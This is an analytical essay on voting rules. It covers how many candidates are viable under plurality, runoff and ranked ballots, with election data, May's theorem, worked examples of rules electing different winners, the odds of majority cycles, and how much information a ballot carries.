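A presidential election usually fills one office for a whole country, so national totals are the right ones to use. The values of N below come from official vote shares. The elections are recent ones chosen to show the range, so their average is not meaningful.

| Election | Rule | N | Third place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico, 2024 | Plurality | 2.2 | 11% |
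| Philippines, 2022 | Plurality | 2.3 | 7% |
| South Korea, 2025 | Plurality | 2.4 | 8% |
| Taiwan, 2024 | Plurality | 2.9 | 26% |
| Turkey, 2023 | Runoff, first round | 2.2 | 5% |
| Brazil, 2022 | Runoff, first round | 2.4 | 4% |
| Colombia, 2022 | Runoff, first round | 3.3 | 24% |
| Poland, 2025 | Runoff, first round | 4.6 | 15% |
| Chile, 2025 | Runoff, first round | 4.9 | 20% |
| France, 2022 | Runoff, first round | 5.2 | 22% |

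The runoff elections vary much more. Turkey and Brazil effectively had two-candidate races, and in both countries the second round was the same contest without the minor candidates. France had 12 candidates and an N above five, but three is a better description of that race than five, because the top three candidates each had between 22% and 28% of the vote and the fourth had 7%. In Chile, by contrast, five candidates had between 12% and 27%.

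Both rules can produce more extreme results. In the first round of Peru's 2021 election, the leader had 19% and N was above nine. Fidel Ramos won the Philippine presidency under plurality in 1992 with less than 24%, and N was 5.8. Philippine parties had been weak since the Marcos dictatorship, and seven candidates each had at least 3%.

France's legislative elections offer an unusually direct count of serious candidates. A candidate can reach the second round by finishing in the top two or by winning votes from at least 12.5% of registered voters. At the turnout of June 2024, that meant about 19% of the votes cast, so as many as five candidates could have qualified in one district. Before more than 200 qualifiers withdrew, 190 of the 501 districts that needed a second round had two qualifiers, 306 had three and only five had four. However, party leaders had already narrowed the field, since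 the left-wing parties had agreed on a single candidate in most districts.

We can't tell how much of this the voting rule causes by comparing countries, because a country with many parties has a good reason to adopt a runoff. Under plurality, it might elect a president whom few people supported. Studies comparing countries or periods have also disagreed. Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini (2016), in *Moderating Political Extremism*, list two that found more candidates under runoffs, as Duverger expected, and two that didn't.

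### Brazilian cities around 200,000 voters

Brazil allows a better comparison because its cities with more than 200,000 registered voters elect mayors by runoff, while smaller ones use plurality. A city with 195,000 voters should otherwise resemble one with 205,000, so if results change sharply at the 200,000 threshold, the voting rule is the likely cause. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

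Fujiwara (2011), in *A Regression Discontinuity Test of Strategic Voting and Duverger's Law*, concluded that plurality voting causes voters to desert third-placed candidates for the top two. The effect was stronger in close races, which is consistent with people switching when their vote might affect the result. Differences in the number of candidates, their parties and their observable characteristics could not explain the effect.

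*Eleições em dois turnos, competição política e gasto público* (Leal 2017) reports that, in Fujiwara's results, moving from plurality to a runoff raised the combined vote share of candidates in third place or lower from 15% to 23%. The share of those in fourth place or lower rose from 4% to 8%. By subtraction, the third-place candidate's share rose from about 11% to about 15%.

These figures don't fit the M+1 rule perfectly. Under that rule, a runoff can support one more viable candidate than plurality can, so most of the extra votes should have gone to third place, but only about half did. The rest went to candidates who were further behind, perhaps because people felt free to vote expressively when a second round was coming. Third-placed candidates also kept about 11% under plurality, so voters were far from deserting them completely.

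Leal added the 2012 elections to the four that Fujiwara had used and found a smaller increase, of 5 percentage points, in the vote share of candidates in third place and below. The effective number of candidates, N, rose by 0.4. N averaged 2.5 in cities with 125,000 to 200,000 voters, so it would be about 2.9 in a similar city just over 200,000. If this holds more widely, a runoff adds less than half an effective candidate, and most of the difference between Turkey and Chile must come from something else.

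The estimates strictly apply only to cities of about this size. Voting is also compulsory in Brazil, so the electorate includes people who would not vote elsewhere. Few Brazilian cities are close to the size threshold, and according to Bordignon and colleagues, Fujiwara acknowledged that the sample was too small to rule out strategic decisions by candidates about whether to run. Most of Fujiwara's estimated effects on the number of candidates were not statistically significant, but all were positive.

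### Italian towns around 15,000 inhabitants

Since 1993, Italian towns with fewer than 15,000 inhabitants have elected their mayors in a single round, while larger towns have held a runoff if no candidate wins a majority. Bordignon and colleagues studied 2,027 mayoral terms in 661 towns with between 10,000 and 20,000 inhabitants.

In theory, parties have more reason to form alliances in a single-round election than in a runoff. Suppose a district has a moderate party on each side of the centre, each with a smaller extreme party beside it, and the moderates are too far apart to work together. In a single round, a moderate who runs without an alliance splits their side's vote and risks losing to an alliance on the other side. Both moderates therefore make deals with the extreme parties beside them, and two candidates run. In a runoff, a moderate can expect to reach the second round without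 an alliance and pick up many of the extreme party's voters there. Neither moderate needs a deal, so all four parties can run.

Towns above the 15,000 line averaged 5.1 candidates for mayor, and those below it averaged 3.6. Part of that difference arises because larger towns tend to attract more candidates anyway. At the line, the runoff added about 1.1 candidates, or 29%. Before 1993, when all these towns used the same system, the number of party lists did not jump at the line.

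A second rule changes at the same threshold, which complicates the comparison. Below 15,000, only one party list can support each candidate for mayor, while above it several can. But the ratio of lists to candidates showed no clear jump at the threshold, so Bordignon and colleagues think this difference matters little.

The more important limitation is that they counted all candidates, including those who could not win. They say many of the additional candidates would come from small extreme parties that no longer needed an alliance. These candidates would lengthen the ballot without making the race more competitive. Still, eliminated candidates had substantial support. In towns that went to a second round, their median combined vote equalled about 30% of eligible voters.

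Bordignon and colleagues also looked for the desertion that Fujiwara had found. If voters under plurality were moving to the top two, third candidates should do worse just below the line than just above it, in races with at least three candidates. They found no such pattern in the Italian data. But candidates may still have expected desertion. A weak candidate who expects to lose votes may make a deal instead of running, and the races that still have three candidates would then be unusual.

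So plurality seems to have narrowed the field at different stages in the two countries. Voters did much of the narrowing in Brazil, while parties in Italian towns had done it before anyone voted. In a passage quoted in Mapping Ignorance's *Single round versus runoff elections* (2016), Bordignon and colleagues warned against extending their results to primaries and said they had not studied how the rule affects the number of parties in the long run.

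### Three serious candidates in São Paulo

São Paulo, Brazil's largest city, is far above the 200,000 threshold. In the first round of its October 2024 mayoral election, the incumbent, Ricardo Nunes, won 29.5% of the vote. Guilherme Boulos, a left-wing member of congress, won 29.1%, and Pablo Marçal, a far-right digital influencer, won 28.1%. Marçal missed the second round by less than a percentage point, as The Irish Times' *Alt right digital influencer loses out by narrow margin* (2024) reported. Polls the day before had shown the three virtually tied, so all three were almost certainly viable.

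Tabata Amaral came fourth with 9.9%, and N was 3.8, again higher than the number of serious candidates. The ratio of fourth-place to third-place votes was 0.35, which suggests that voters recognised Amaral was not a serious candidate but many of her supporters stayed with her.

Marçal had risen from political obscurity with little money and no television advertisements. He attracted attention on social media instead, and voters then saw from the polls that he could win. His rise is hard to reconcile with the theory that donors and party leaders decide early on who is viable.

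New York's mayoral election of November 2025 also had three well-known candidates, but it was closer to a two-way race. Polls in October commonly put the Republican, Curtis Sliwa, in the mid-teens. The day before the election, Donald Trump urged New Yorkers to vote for Andrew Cuomo, a former governor running as an independent, instead of Sliwa, his own party's nominee. The Democrat, Zohran Mamdani, won 50.8% of the vote, Cuomo 41.3% and Sliwa 7%, so N was 2.3. Under plurality, voters in New York needed only to see that Sliwa was third, whereas voters in São Paulo would have had to work out which of three nearly equal candidates was going to miss the runoff.

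### Primaries and ranked ballots

American party primaries often have more serious candidates than general elections do, especially when no incumbent is running. J. D. Vance won Ohio's 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate with 32%, and his three closest rivals had 24%, 23% and 12%, for an N of 4.3. In Pennsylvania's Republican Senate primary that year, the top three candidates had 31%, 31% and 25%, for an N of 3.8. Mikie Sherrill won the 2025 Democratic primary for governor of New Jersey with 34%, and five others had between 7% and 21%, for an N of 4.7.

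All three were plurality elections, so the M+1 rule would allow at most two viable candidates in each. But without party labels, primary voters find it hard to agree about who is trailing. Many of the candidates are also new to them, and polls can change quickly in the last weeks. N still overstates the competition in some cases, such as Sherrill's, where her nearest rival was 13 points behind.

California's all-party primaries look similar. Reported vote shares in the June 2026 race for governor imply an N between 4.6 and 5, depending on how the smaller candidates divided their votes. N was above 6 in State Senate District 24 and 3.7 in the Los Angeles mayoral race.

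For instant-runoff elections, such as those for Australia's House of Representatives, we can calculate N from first preferences. In 2025, Labor had 34.6% of first preferences nationally, the Liberal–National Coalition 31.8%, the Greens 12.2% and One Nation 6.4%. The national N was a little over 4, and N in a typical district was probably somewhat lower, for the reason given at the start of this section. Labor and the Coalition were still the main contenders in most districts, but some inner-city districts have three-way races. In Macnamara, in Melbourne, Labor had 31.8% of first preferences in 2022, the Greens 29.7% and the Liberals 29.0%.

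American instant-runoff elections vary more. In Maine's second congressional district in 2018, the Republican and the Democrat each had about 46% of first preferences, and N was 2.3. New York City's Democratic mayoral primary had an N of 5.0 in 2021 and 3.0 in 2025, under the same rule. San Francisco's 2024 mayoral election was as close to a four-way race as a large city is likely to have. The top four candidates had 26%, 24%, 23% and 18% of first preferences, and N was 4.6.

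First preferences are an imperfect guide to the number of serious candidates under instant-runoff voting, because a candidate can start third and still win on transfers. They also can't show whether the rule attracted more candidates or whether the cities using it would have had crowded races anyway.

### Where "about three" fits

The table summarizes these results. The last column is a judgement based on how close the leading candidates were and how much was known before the vote. The ranges come from the examples above, so other elections will sometimes fall outside them.

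| Type of election | N | Third-place share | Usually viable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality districts outside Canada, India and the UK | Mostly under 2.5 | Mostly under 10% | 1 or 2 |
| Districts in Canada, India and the UK, in Singer's data | About 2.9 | 13% | 1 or 2, sometimes 3 |
| British constituencies, 2024 | 3.4 | 15% | 2, often 3 |
| Presidential elections by plurality | 2.2–2.9 | 7–26% | 2, sometimes 3 |
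| Presidential elections by runoff, first round | 2.2–5.2 | 4–24% | 2 to 5 |
| Brazilian cities just under 200,000 voters | About 2.5 | About 11% | 2 |
| Brazilian cities just over 200,000 voters | About 2.9 | About 15% | 2 or 3 |
| US party primaries without an incumbent | 3.8–4.7 | 16–25% | 3 or more |
| Australian first preferences | About 4 | 12% | 2, sometimes 3 |
| US instant-runoff first preferences | 2.3–5.0 | 6–23% | 2 to 4 |

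Most general elections under plurality have closer to two viable candidates than three. This holds even in countries where N is close to three, because the third candidate in an average Canadian, Indian or British district has finished far behind. In these elections, "about three" is accurate only if it counts every candidate who can affect the result, including spoilers. It is too high for many safe seats, where only the size of the majority is uncertain.

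An estimate of three viable candidates fits best in the first round of competitive runoffs, such as those in São Paulo, Los Angeles and France's presidential election. It also fits a minority of plurality races, including Taiwan's in 2024 and perhaps a sixth or more of British constituencies that year. N was between three and four in most of these elections, and sometimes higher, because small candidates kept some support. N therefore often overstates the number of viable candidates by about one.

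Races with four or more serious candidates are too common to treat as anomalies. They are most common where party labels don't help voters decide which candidates to abandon, as in open primaries, nonpartisan city elections such as San Francisco's, and countries with weak or rapidly changing parties.

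## How voting rules can disagree with two, three and four candidates

How much voting rules can disagree depends on the number of viable candidates. With two candidates, all seven rules elect the same person if voters use their ballots fully. With three, the rules can produce three different winners.

### Two candidates and May's theorem

With only A and B on the ballot, plurality, runoffs, IRV, Condorcet methods and the Borda count all count how many voters prefer each candidate, since Borda gives one point for first place and none for second. Under approval voting, marking both candidates or neither leaves the gap between them unchanged, so a voter who wants to affect the result marks only one. Under score voting, a voter has the most influence by giving one candidate the top score and the other the bottom score.

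If voters don't do this, score voting can overrule a majority. Suppose 60 voters slightly prefer A and give A 100 and B 90, while 40 strongly prefer B and give B 100 and A 0. B wins by 9,400 points to 6,000. But each of the 60 can help A by cutting B's score to zero, and once 38 of them do, A wins by 6,000 to 5,980. Robert Weber, in *Approval Voting*, concludes that if everyone votes in their own interest in a single election, the candidate a majority slightly prefers must win. A system could reward strong preferences by giving voters a limited number of votes to spread over several elections, but none of the seven rules does that.

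Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two candidates that meets three conditions:

- **Anonymity:** if two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter swaps A and B, the result swaps too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** if a candidate is winning or tied and a voter switches to that candidate, the candidate wins outright.

Anonymity rules out giving some voters extra votes. Neutrality rules out favouring one side, such as by requiring a two-thirds majority to change the status quo. Positive responsiveness rules out declaring a tie whenever the result is merely close.

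Holliday and Pacuit (2023) sketch the proof in *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives*. Suppose A leads 55–45 and some rule meeting the conditions still lets B win or tie. By anonymity and neutrality, that rule must also let A win or tie when A trails 45–55. If ten of A's voters now switch to B, positive responsiveness makes B the only winner, because B was already winning or tied. But A now trails 45–55, so the rule must let A win or tie. This is a contradiction, so A must be the only winner at 55–45. The same reasoning works for any lead.

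Majority rule meets all three conditions, so they are necessary and sufficient, as *Formalizing May's Theorem* (2022) notes. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) gives a version for an odd number of voters and a rule that must always pick one winner. Its third condition is weaker, requiring only that extra support never hurts a candidate.

May's theorem shows that in a two-way race, no fair way of counting which candidate each voter prefers gives a different winner from plurality. Because the theorem doesn't account for how strong those preferences are, it can't show that the majority's choice is better for voters overall than a candidate whom a minority strongly prefers.

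### Which rules merge with three candidates

With three candidates, removing the last-place candidate leaves the top two, so IRV and a top-two runoff elect the same person if voters' rankings are complete and sincere. As McCune and Wilson (2026) point out in *Can Ranked-Choice Voting Elect the Least Popular Candidate?*, the IRV count takes at most two rounds, and the winner is always either the plurality winner or the runner-up. The two rules can still elect different people in real elections, because some people vote in only one round of a runoff or change their minds between rounds, and an IRV ballot that ranks only the eliminated candidate isn't counted in the final round.

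Even a third candidate with little support can cause IRV and plurality to elect different winners. In a 48/46/6 race, the runner-up wins under IRV if five of every six supporters of the third candidate prefer the runner-up to the leader.

IRV misses a Condorcet winner under much narrower conditions. With three candidates, a Condorcet winner who survives the first elimination wins the final, because they beat either rival head to head. So IRV misses the Condorcet winner only when that candidate has the fewest first places, which can't happen if they have more than a third of them. Plurality sometimes elects a Condorcet loser, a candidate who loses to every rival head to head, but IRV never does, because that candidate would lose the final.

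Even when three candidates form a cycle, most of the leading Condorcet methods agree. Minimax elects the candidate whose worst head-to-head defeat is the smallest. Holliday and Pacuit list five more complex methods (Kemeny, Ranked Pairs, Beat Path, Split Cycle and Stable Voting) that, with three candidates, give the same result as Minimax or differ only in how they break its ties.

McCune and Wilson give an example with 19 voters:

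- 6 rank A>B>C
- 8 rank B>C>A
- 4 rank C>A>B
- 1 ranks C>B>A

A beats B 10–9, B beats C 14–5, and C beats A 13–6. Minimax elects B, whose only defeat is by one vote. IRV removes C and elects A, although A has the lowest Borda score, 16 points against 23 for B and 18 for C. Another Condorcet method, which uses IRV whenever there is no Condorcet winner, would also elect A.

Holliday and Pacuit argue for the Minimax answer by adding conditions to May's. The two main ones are that adding a voter who ranks the winner first shouldn't make the winner lose, and that a candidate who would win without a newcomer, and who beats the newcomer head to head, shouldn't lose to a third candidate because the newcomer runs. Together with some technical conditions, these determine the winner of every three-candidate election except for ties. The result is less decisive than May's because other conditions lead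 to other rules, and Holliday and Pacuit leave open which set is better.

Rules that give fixed points for each place also merge into one family. Take a rule that gives 5, 3 and 1 points. Subtracting 1 from each number and dividing by 4 gives 1, 0.5 and 0, and the candidates finish in the same order as before. The rule is the Borda count in different units. Any such rule reduces in the same way to the weights (1, s, 0), where s is the value of second place compared with first:

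- Plurality has s = 0.
- The Borda count has s = 0.5.
- A rule under which everyone votes against one candidate has s = 1.

Approval voting lets each voter choose between s = 0 and s = 1, because marking two of the three candidates has the same effect on the gaps between them as voting against the third. Score voting lets each voter choose any s from 0 to 1, provided they give their favourite the top score and their last choice the bottom one. With three candidates, these four rules differ only in how much a second choice counts and whether the voter or the rule decides how much.

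When a scoring rule gives 1 point for first place, s for second and 0 for third, the value of s can matter even if one candidate has a majority. If 60 voters rank A>B>C and 40 rank B>C>A, A gets 60 points and B gets 40 + 60s, so B wins whenever s is more than 1/3. The Borda count, which sets s to 1/2, elects B, while plurality, IRV and every Condorcet method elect A.

### One electorate with three different winners

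Suppose 100 voters have these preferences:

- 40 rank L>C>R
- 35 rank R>C>L
- 19 rank C>R>L
- 6 rank C>L>R

These fit an ordinary election with a left-wing candidate, a centrist and a right-wing candidate. Nobody ranks the centrist last.

| Count | L | C | R | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 40 | 25 | 35 | L |
| IRV, final round | 46 | Out | 54 | R |
| Borda points | 86 | 125 | 89 | C |
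| Head-to-head wins | 0 | 2 | 1 | C |

Plurality elects L, although L would lose to either rival head-to-head. IRV eliminates C, whose supporters split 19–6 in R's favour, so R beats L 54–46. A top-two runoff also elects R. C beats L 60–40 and R 65–35, so every Condorcet method elects C. The Borda count also elects C.

With weights (1, s, 0), L has 40 + 6s points, C has 25 + 75s and R has 35 + 19s. L wins when s is below about 0.22, and C wins when it is above that. R passes L only when s is above about 0.38, and by then C is well ahead of both. So no fixed-point rule would elect R, the IRV winner, here.

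Under approval voting, the winner depends on how many voters also mark their second choice:

- **L wins** if everyone marks only their favourite. The count is L 40, R 35, C 25.
- **R wins** if C's supporters mark their second choice and nobody else does. The count is R 54, L 46, C 25.
- **C wins** if at least 30 of the 75 supporters of L and R also mark C, whatever C's own supporters do.

All of these ballots are sincere, because every voter who marks a candidate also marks everyone they prefer to that candidate. The rankings alone therefore don't determine who wins under approval voting. The result also depends on how much L's and R's supporters like C. Under score voting on a scale from 0 to 100, if everyone gives their favourite 100 and their last choice 0, C is sure to win when those supporters give C an average of at least 40.

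Which candidates are spoilers also depends on the rule. Under plurality, both losers are spoilers, because C would beat L if R withdrew, and R would beat L if C withdrew. Under IRV, only L is a spoiler, because C would beat R if L withdrew. L's supporters all prefer C to R, so they would have preferred the result if L had withdrawn. Under a Condorcet method, there is no spoiler.

As this example shows, three candidates are enough for plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods to elect three different people. Having only three viable candidates therefore doesn't guarantee that the choice of rule matters little. How much it matters in practice depends on how often voters have preferences like these.

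Such a split can also occur when some voters don't rank every candidate. *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting* (McCune, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 480 voters, 50 of whom rank only one candidate. The plurality winner has 180 first places, and IRV elects the runner-up by 240 to 230. The candidate in third place beats both head to head and wins under the Borda count.

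The third candidate's strength makes a large difference, though. To be the Condorcet winner, C needs a majority against each rival. In each matchup, if C's first-place votes fall short of a majority, the rest must come from voters who rank the other rival first.

| First places (L/R/C) | L supporters who must prefer C to R | R supporters who must prefer C to L |
|---|---|---|
| 40/35/25 | 26 of 40 | 26 of 35 |
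| 45/40/15 | 36 of 45 | 36 of 40 |
| 48/46/6 | 45 of 48 | 45 of 46 |

With 25% of first places, C can easily reach these numbers by standing between the other two candidates. With 6%, C needs almost all of the other two candidates' supporters to rank C second. So a weak third candidate can easily make plurality and IRV disagree, but will rarely be a Condorcet winner whom neither rule elects. But plurality results may understate C's sincere support, because some of C's supporters may have voted for one of the leaders.

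How often voting rules seriously disagree also depends on how voters divide. McCune and Wilson simulated three-candidate elections in which voters preferred candidates close to them on two issues. When opinions clustered around one centre, IRV elected the candidate with the lowest Borda score in 0.3% of elections. When voters and candidates fell into opposing camps on both issues, it did so in 12%.

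### What a fourth candidate adds

With four candidates, IRV and a top-two runoff can elect different people. Suppose L, C, D and R stand in that order from left to right, and 100 voters have these preferences:

- 34 rank L>C>D>R
- 30 rank R>D>C>L
- 20 rank C>D>R>L
- 16 rank D>C>R>L

Under a runoff, L and R advance, and R wins 66–34. IRV eliminates D first, and D's 16 votes go to C. C then has 36 votes, L has 34 and R has 30, so R is eliminated next and C beats L 66–34. C starts in third place and still wins, which can't happen under IRV with three candidates.

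D is a spoiler under the runoff but not under IRV. D loses under both rules, but if D withdrew from the runoff, C would lead the first round and win the second.

IRV and a runoff can disagree only if votes transferred from candidates below third place change which two reach the final. That is unlikely when the top three are far ahead of the rest and second place is well ahead of third. But in São Paulo's 2024 race, where the third-place candidate narrowly missed the runoff, the fourth candidate's supporters could have changed the final pair under IRV.

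With four candidates, it can also make sense for a strategic voter to skip one candidate on an approval ballot and mark another they like less. This can't happen with three, where the voter always marks their favourite, never marks their last choice, and only has to decide whether to mark the middle one. In one of Weber's examples, a voter thinks the only possible close races are between their first and second choices and between their third and fourth. This voter should mark the first and third choices but not the second. Such a ballot requires unusual expectations. If each candidate's relative chance of being in contention is the same whoever the opponent is, voters only have to decide how far down their ranking to mark.

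The leading Condorcet methods can also disagree when there are four candidates. With three candidates and no ties, if there is a Condorcet loser, there is also a Condorcet winner, because one of the other two beats the other. With four, the other three can form a cycle. *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) gives an example in which D loses to every rival, but never by more than five votes, while A, B and C beat one another in a cycle by 7, 9 and 11 votes. Minimax elects D, whose worst defeat is the smallest. Ranked Pairs accepts the largest defeats first and ignores any that would complete a cycle, so it ignores the seven-vote defeat and elects the candidate who suffered it.

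Fixed-point rules also become harder to compare with four candidates, because each rule is defined by two numbers, the values of second and third place, instead of one. Two rules can give second place the same value and still disagree because they give third place different values.

### How often majorities cycle

Neither of the 100-voter examples contains a cycle, so rules can disagree even when there is a Condorcet winner. Cycles are another source of disagreement, and they become more common as the number of candidates grows.

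The usual way to estimate their frequency is with a model called the impartial culture, in which each voter picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. In a large electorate, A then beats B half the time and C half the time. If the two results were independent, A would win both a quarter of the time. The same would be true of B and C, so three quarters of elections would have a Condorcet winner.

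But the results are related. Three rankings put A above B: A>B>C, A>C>B and C>A>B. Two of them also put A above C. This gives the two results a correlation of 1/3, which raises A's chance of winning both to

1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π) ≈ 0.304

Each candidate has the same chance, so the probability of a Condorcet winner is three times this, or 91.2%. The other 8.8% of elections have a cycle.

For m candidates, Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, give an older formula for one candidate's chance of being the Condorcet winner:

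(1/√π) ∫ e^(−u²) [1 − Φ(u)]^(m−1) du

The integral runs over all values of u, and Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. We can think of u as bad luck that affects all of a candidate's contests. For a given u, the candidate beats any one rival with probability 1 − Φ(u), and has to beat all m − 1 rivals. Multiplying the integral by m gives the chance that someone is the Condorcet winner. Harrison-Trainor's figures for large electorates show how quickly this chance falls as m grows.

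| Candidates | No Condorcet winner | A cycle anywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 17.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 47% |
| 10 | 48.9% | Not given |

The middle column matters more for choosing a winner. With four or more candidates, one can beat all the others while those others form a cycle among themselves. That cycle makes it hard to say who came second, but it doesn't affect who wins under a Condorcet method.

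The number of voters matters less than the number of candidates. With three candidates, the chance of having no Condorcet winner is already 5.6% with three voters and 8.2% with 15.

These figures overstate how often cycles occur in politics, because every head-to-head contest in the model is extremely close. As Harrison-Trainor notes, the typical margin is around the square root of the number of voters. With 100,000 voters, that is about 300 votes, and all three contests are usually about that close at once. But if each voter has even a 51% chance of preferring A to B, A's expected lead is 2,000 votes, more than six times the typical chance variation.

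Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, proved that with three candidates and a very large electorate, no distribution of preferences makes cycles more likely than impartial culture does, unless majority preferences in the underlying population already form a cycle. They conjecture that the same is true for more candidates. Other models give lower chances of a cycle. The chance is 5.6% in simulations where voters can rank candidates as equal, and 1/16, or 6.25%, in a model where all possible vote totals for the six rankings are equally likely.

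*Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles* (List 2001) shows that slight but systematic departures from equally likely rankings usually push the chance of a cycle towards zero as the electorate grows. But if the population's preferences already form a cycle, the chance approaches 100%. So we need to know what pattern of preferences produces a cycle and whether real voters have it.

List gives an exact test for three candidates, which he credits to Nicholas Miller. The test removes pairs of voters whose rankings are exact opposites, which leaves at most three kinds of ranking. There is a cycle if the three are rotations of one another, such as A>B>C, B>C>A and C>A>B, and each makes up less than half of the remaining voters. In the 19-voter example, 17 voters remain, in groups of five, eight and four. Eight is less than half of 17, so there is a cycle. In the three-candidate example with 100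 voters, the remaining rankings are L>C>R, C>R>L and C>L>R. The last isn't a rotation of the other two, so there is no cycle.

This pattern can't occur if all voters place the candidates in the same order from left to right and prefer those closer to their own position. McCune and Wilson note that the candidate closest to the median voter is then the Condorcet winner. Real voters fit a single left–right line only partly, but Richard Niemi found in a 1969 study that cycles became less likely as more voters' rankings fitted a common order (described in Feld and Grofman's 1986 paper, *Partial single-peakedness*).

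McCune, Jones and colleagues used a large American survey to simulate elections with more realistic voters, some of whom didn't rank every candidate. More than 99% of these elections had a Condorcet winner. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the simulations placed voters and candidates on a single line, which already makes cycles unlikely.

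## How much information a ballot carries, and how much of it can matter

The Center for Range Voting's *Why Range Voting is Better than Approval Voting* gives the reformers' case for richer ballots: "The more information voters can submit in their vote, the better" the result should be for them.

Supporters of rival reforms also use this argument against one another. FairVote, which campaigns for IRV, calls approval voting "Less Expressive and More Subjective" in *Ranked Choice Voting vs. Approval Voting*. Supporters of STAR (Score Then Automatic Runoff) voting think rankings are also too limited. Under STAR, voters score each candidate from 0 to 5, the two with the highest totals become finalists, and each ballot then counts as one vote for whichever finalist the voter scored higher. Wolk, Quinn and Ogren (2023) argue in *STAR Voting, equality of voice, and voter satisfaction* that this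 ballot "conveys more than a ranked ballot" because it also shows how strong a voter's preferences are and lets the voter rate candidates equally.

In *Range Voting versus other voting systems* (2007), Warren Smith, a co-founder of the Center for Range Voting, orders the common ballots from least to most expressive as plurality, approval, rankings and scores. He adds that rankings are worse than approval in one way, because they leave out strength of preference. But the reformer eigentaylor, in *Why I Currently Only Support Approval*, values outcomes "far more than the depth of the ballot".

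### Counting the possible ballots

The most information a ballot can carry, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to fill it in. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If a ballot can be filled in eight ways, it can carry three bits, because three such questions are enough to identify which way a voter chose.

With k candidates, a plurality ballot has k possibilities. A full ranking has k!, which is k × (k−1) × … × 1. An approval ballot has 2^k, since voters can mark each candidate or not, but marking everyone has the same effect as marking no one. Without those two, 2^k − 2 ballots can affect the result. (Steven Brams and Peter Fishburn's 1978 article, which is also called *Approval Voting*, gives one more for both plurality and approval because it counts abstention as a choice.)

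| Candidates | Plurality | Approval | Full ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 (1.00 bits) | 2 (1.00 bits) | 2 (1.00 bits) |
| 3 | 3 (1.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) | 6 (2.58 bits) |
| 4 | 4 (2.00 bits) | 14 (3.81 bits) | 24 (4.58 bits) |
| 5 | 5 (2.32 bits) | 30 (4.91 bits) | 120 (6.91 bits) |
| 10 | 10 (3.32 bits) | 1,022 (10.00 bits) | 3,628,800 (21.79 bits) |

With three candidates, approval voting and ranking allow the same number of meaningfully different ballots. By that measure, FairVote's complaint that approval voting is less expressive is wrong for three candidates but right for four or more, and the gap grows quickly as candidates are added.

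The two ballots still carry different information. If we describe each voter by their ranking of three candidates and by whether their middle choice is closer to their favourite or to their last choice, there are 12 types of voter, or 3.58 bits. Each ballot loses one of those bits. A ranking leaves out where the middle choice lies. An approval ballot shows this, if voters mark the middle choice only when it's closer to the favourite, but it leaves out part of the order. A voter who marks only A might prefer B to C or C to B, and a voter who marks A and B might prefer either of them.

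### Why a score ballot can shrink to an approval ballot

Score ballots have many more possibilities. With three candidates and scores from 0 to 5, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ballots, or 7.75 bits. But many of them have the same effect. Scores of 5, 4 and 3 change the gaps between the candidates' totals exactly as 2, 1 and 0 do, so we can subtract the lowest score on a ballot from all three without changing its effect. The 125 ballots with no zero therefore duplicate ballots that have one, which leaves 91. One of those gives every candidate 0 and has no effect.

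Voters also have a reason to use both ends of the scale. Smith (2009) writes in *Range Voting and Best Voting Systems* that in a three-candidate race, giving your favourite the top score and your last choice the bottom score "can never hurt you". If everyone does this, voters only have to decide how to score the middle candidate. Six rankings and four scores between 0 and 5 make 24 possible ballots. The middle candidate ties with the top or the bottom on six more, for a total of 30 ballots, or 4.9 bits.

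Voters who care only about who wins also have no reason to cast most of those 30 ballots. For the voter from earlier who values a win by C at 10, by L at 6 and by R at 0, a plurality vote for L was worth 6·p(LR) − 4p, where p(LR) is the chance of an L–R tie and p is the chance of each tie involving C. On a score ballot, each point for L has a value proportional to this amount.

In a large election, the fifth point for L is as likely to make a difference as the first, so this voter should give L all five points if one point helps and 0 if one point does harm. L should get a 5 if an L–R tie is more than two thirds as likely as each of the ties involving C. A score of 3 is never better than the better of 0 and 5, and it matches it only if 6·p(LR) = 4p. The calculation in Weber's *Approval Voting* works the same way, and the voter marks a candidate if the expected gain is positive.

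We can also see this without calculating any probabilities. On average, scores of 5, 3 and 0 have the same effect as voting 5, 5, 0 with 60% probability and 5, 0, 0 otherwise, and a mixture of two ballots can't be better than the better of the two. *Preference Intensity Representation* generalises this point. If two rules add up points and offer the same ballots apart from mixtures, abstentions and a change of scale, they are strategically equivalent in large elections.

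The table compares three scales for an election with three candidates. The counts in the third column include the ballot that rates all candidates the same.

| Scale | All ballots | With different effects | Using both ends | Using only the ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 (approval) | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 0–5 | 216 | 91 | 30 | 6 |
| 0–99 | 1,000,000 | 29,701 | 594 | 6 |

So only six of the million possible ballots remain, and approval voting offers the same six. The Center for Range Voting accepts this and says there would be no reason to prefer score voting if every voter were strategic.

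The argument depends on a large electorate. In *Overstating*, Nuñez and Laslier (2010) found that strategic voters exaggerate in large elections but need not when there are few voters. The argument also doesn't apply to STAR, where someone who gives two candidates a 5 has no say between them if both become finalists, so it can be better to give one of them a 4.

Many people don't vote as the argument predicts, at least in surveys. Smith and Doug Greene asked New York voters in 2004 to score the presidential candidates from 0 to 99. About a quarter gave only 0s and 99s, and fewer than 43% used both scores. Most had never heard of the rule and took about a minute to vote. *Comparing Voting Methods* (Igersheim, Durand and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 2,347 Americans just before the 2016 presidential election. Participants often gave scores between 0 and 5, and these scores closely resembled their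 answers to a separate question about how much they honestly wanted each candidate to win. But the votes in these surveys didn't affect any election, and no campaign was telling people how to make the most of their ballots.

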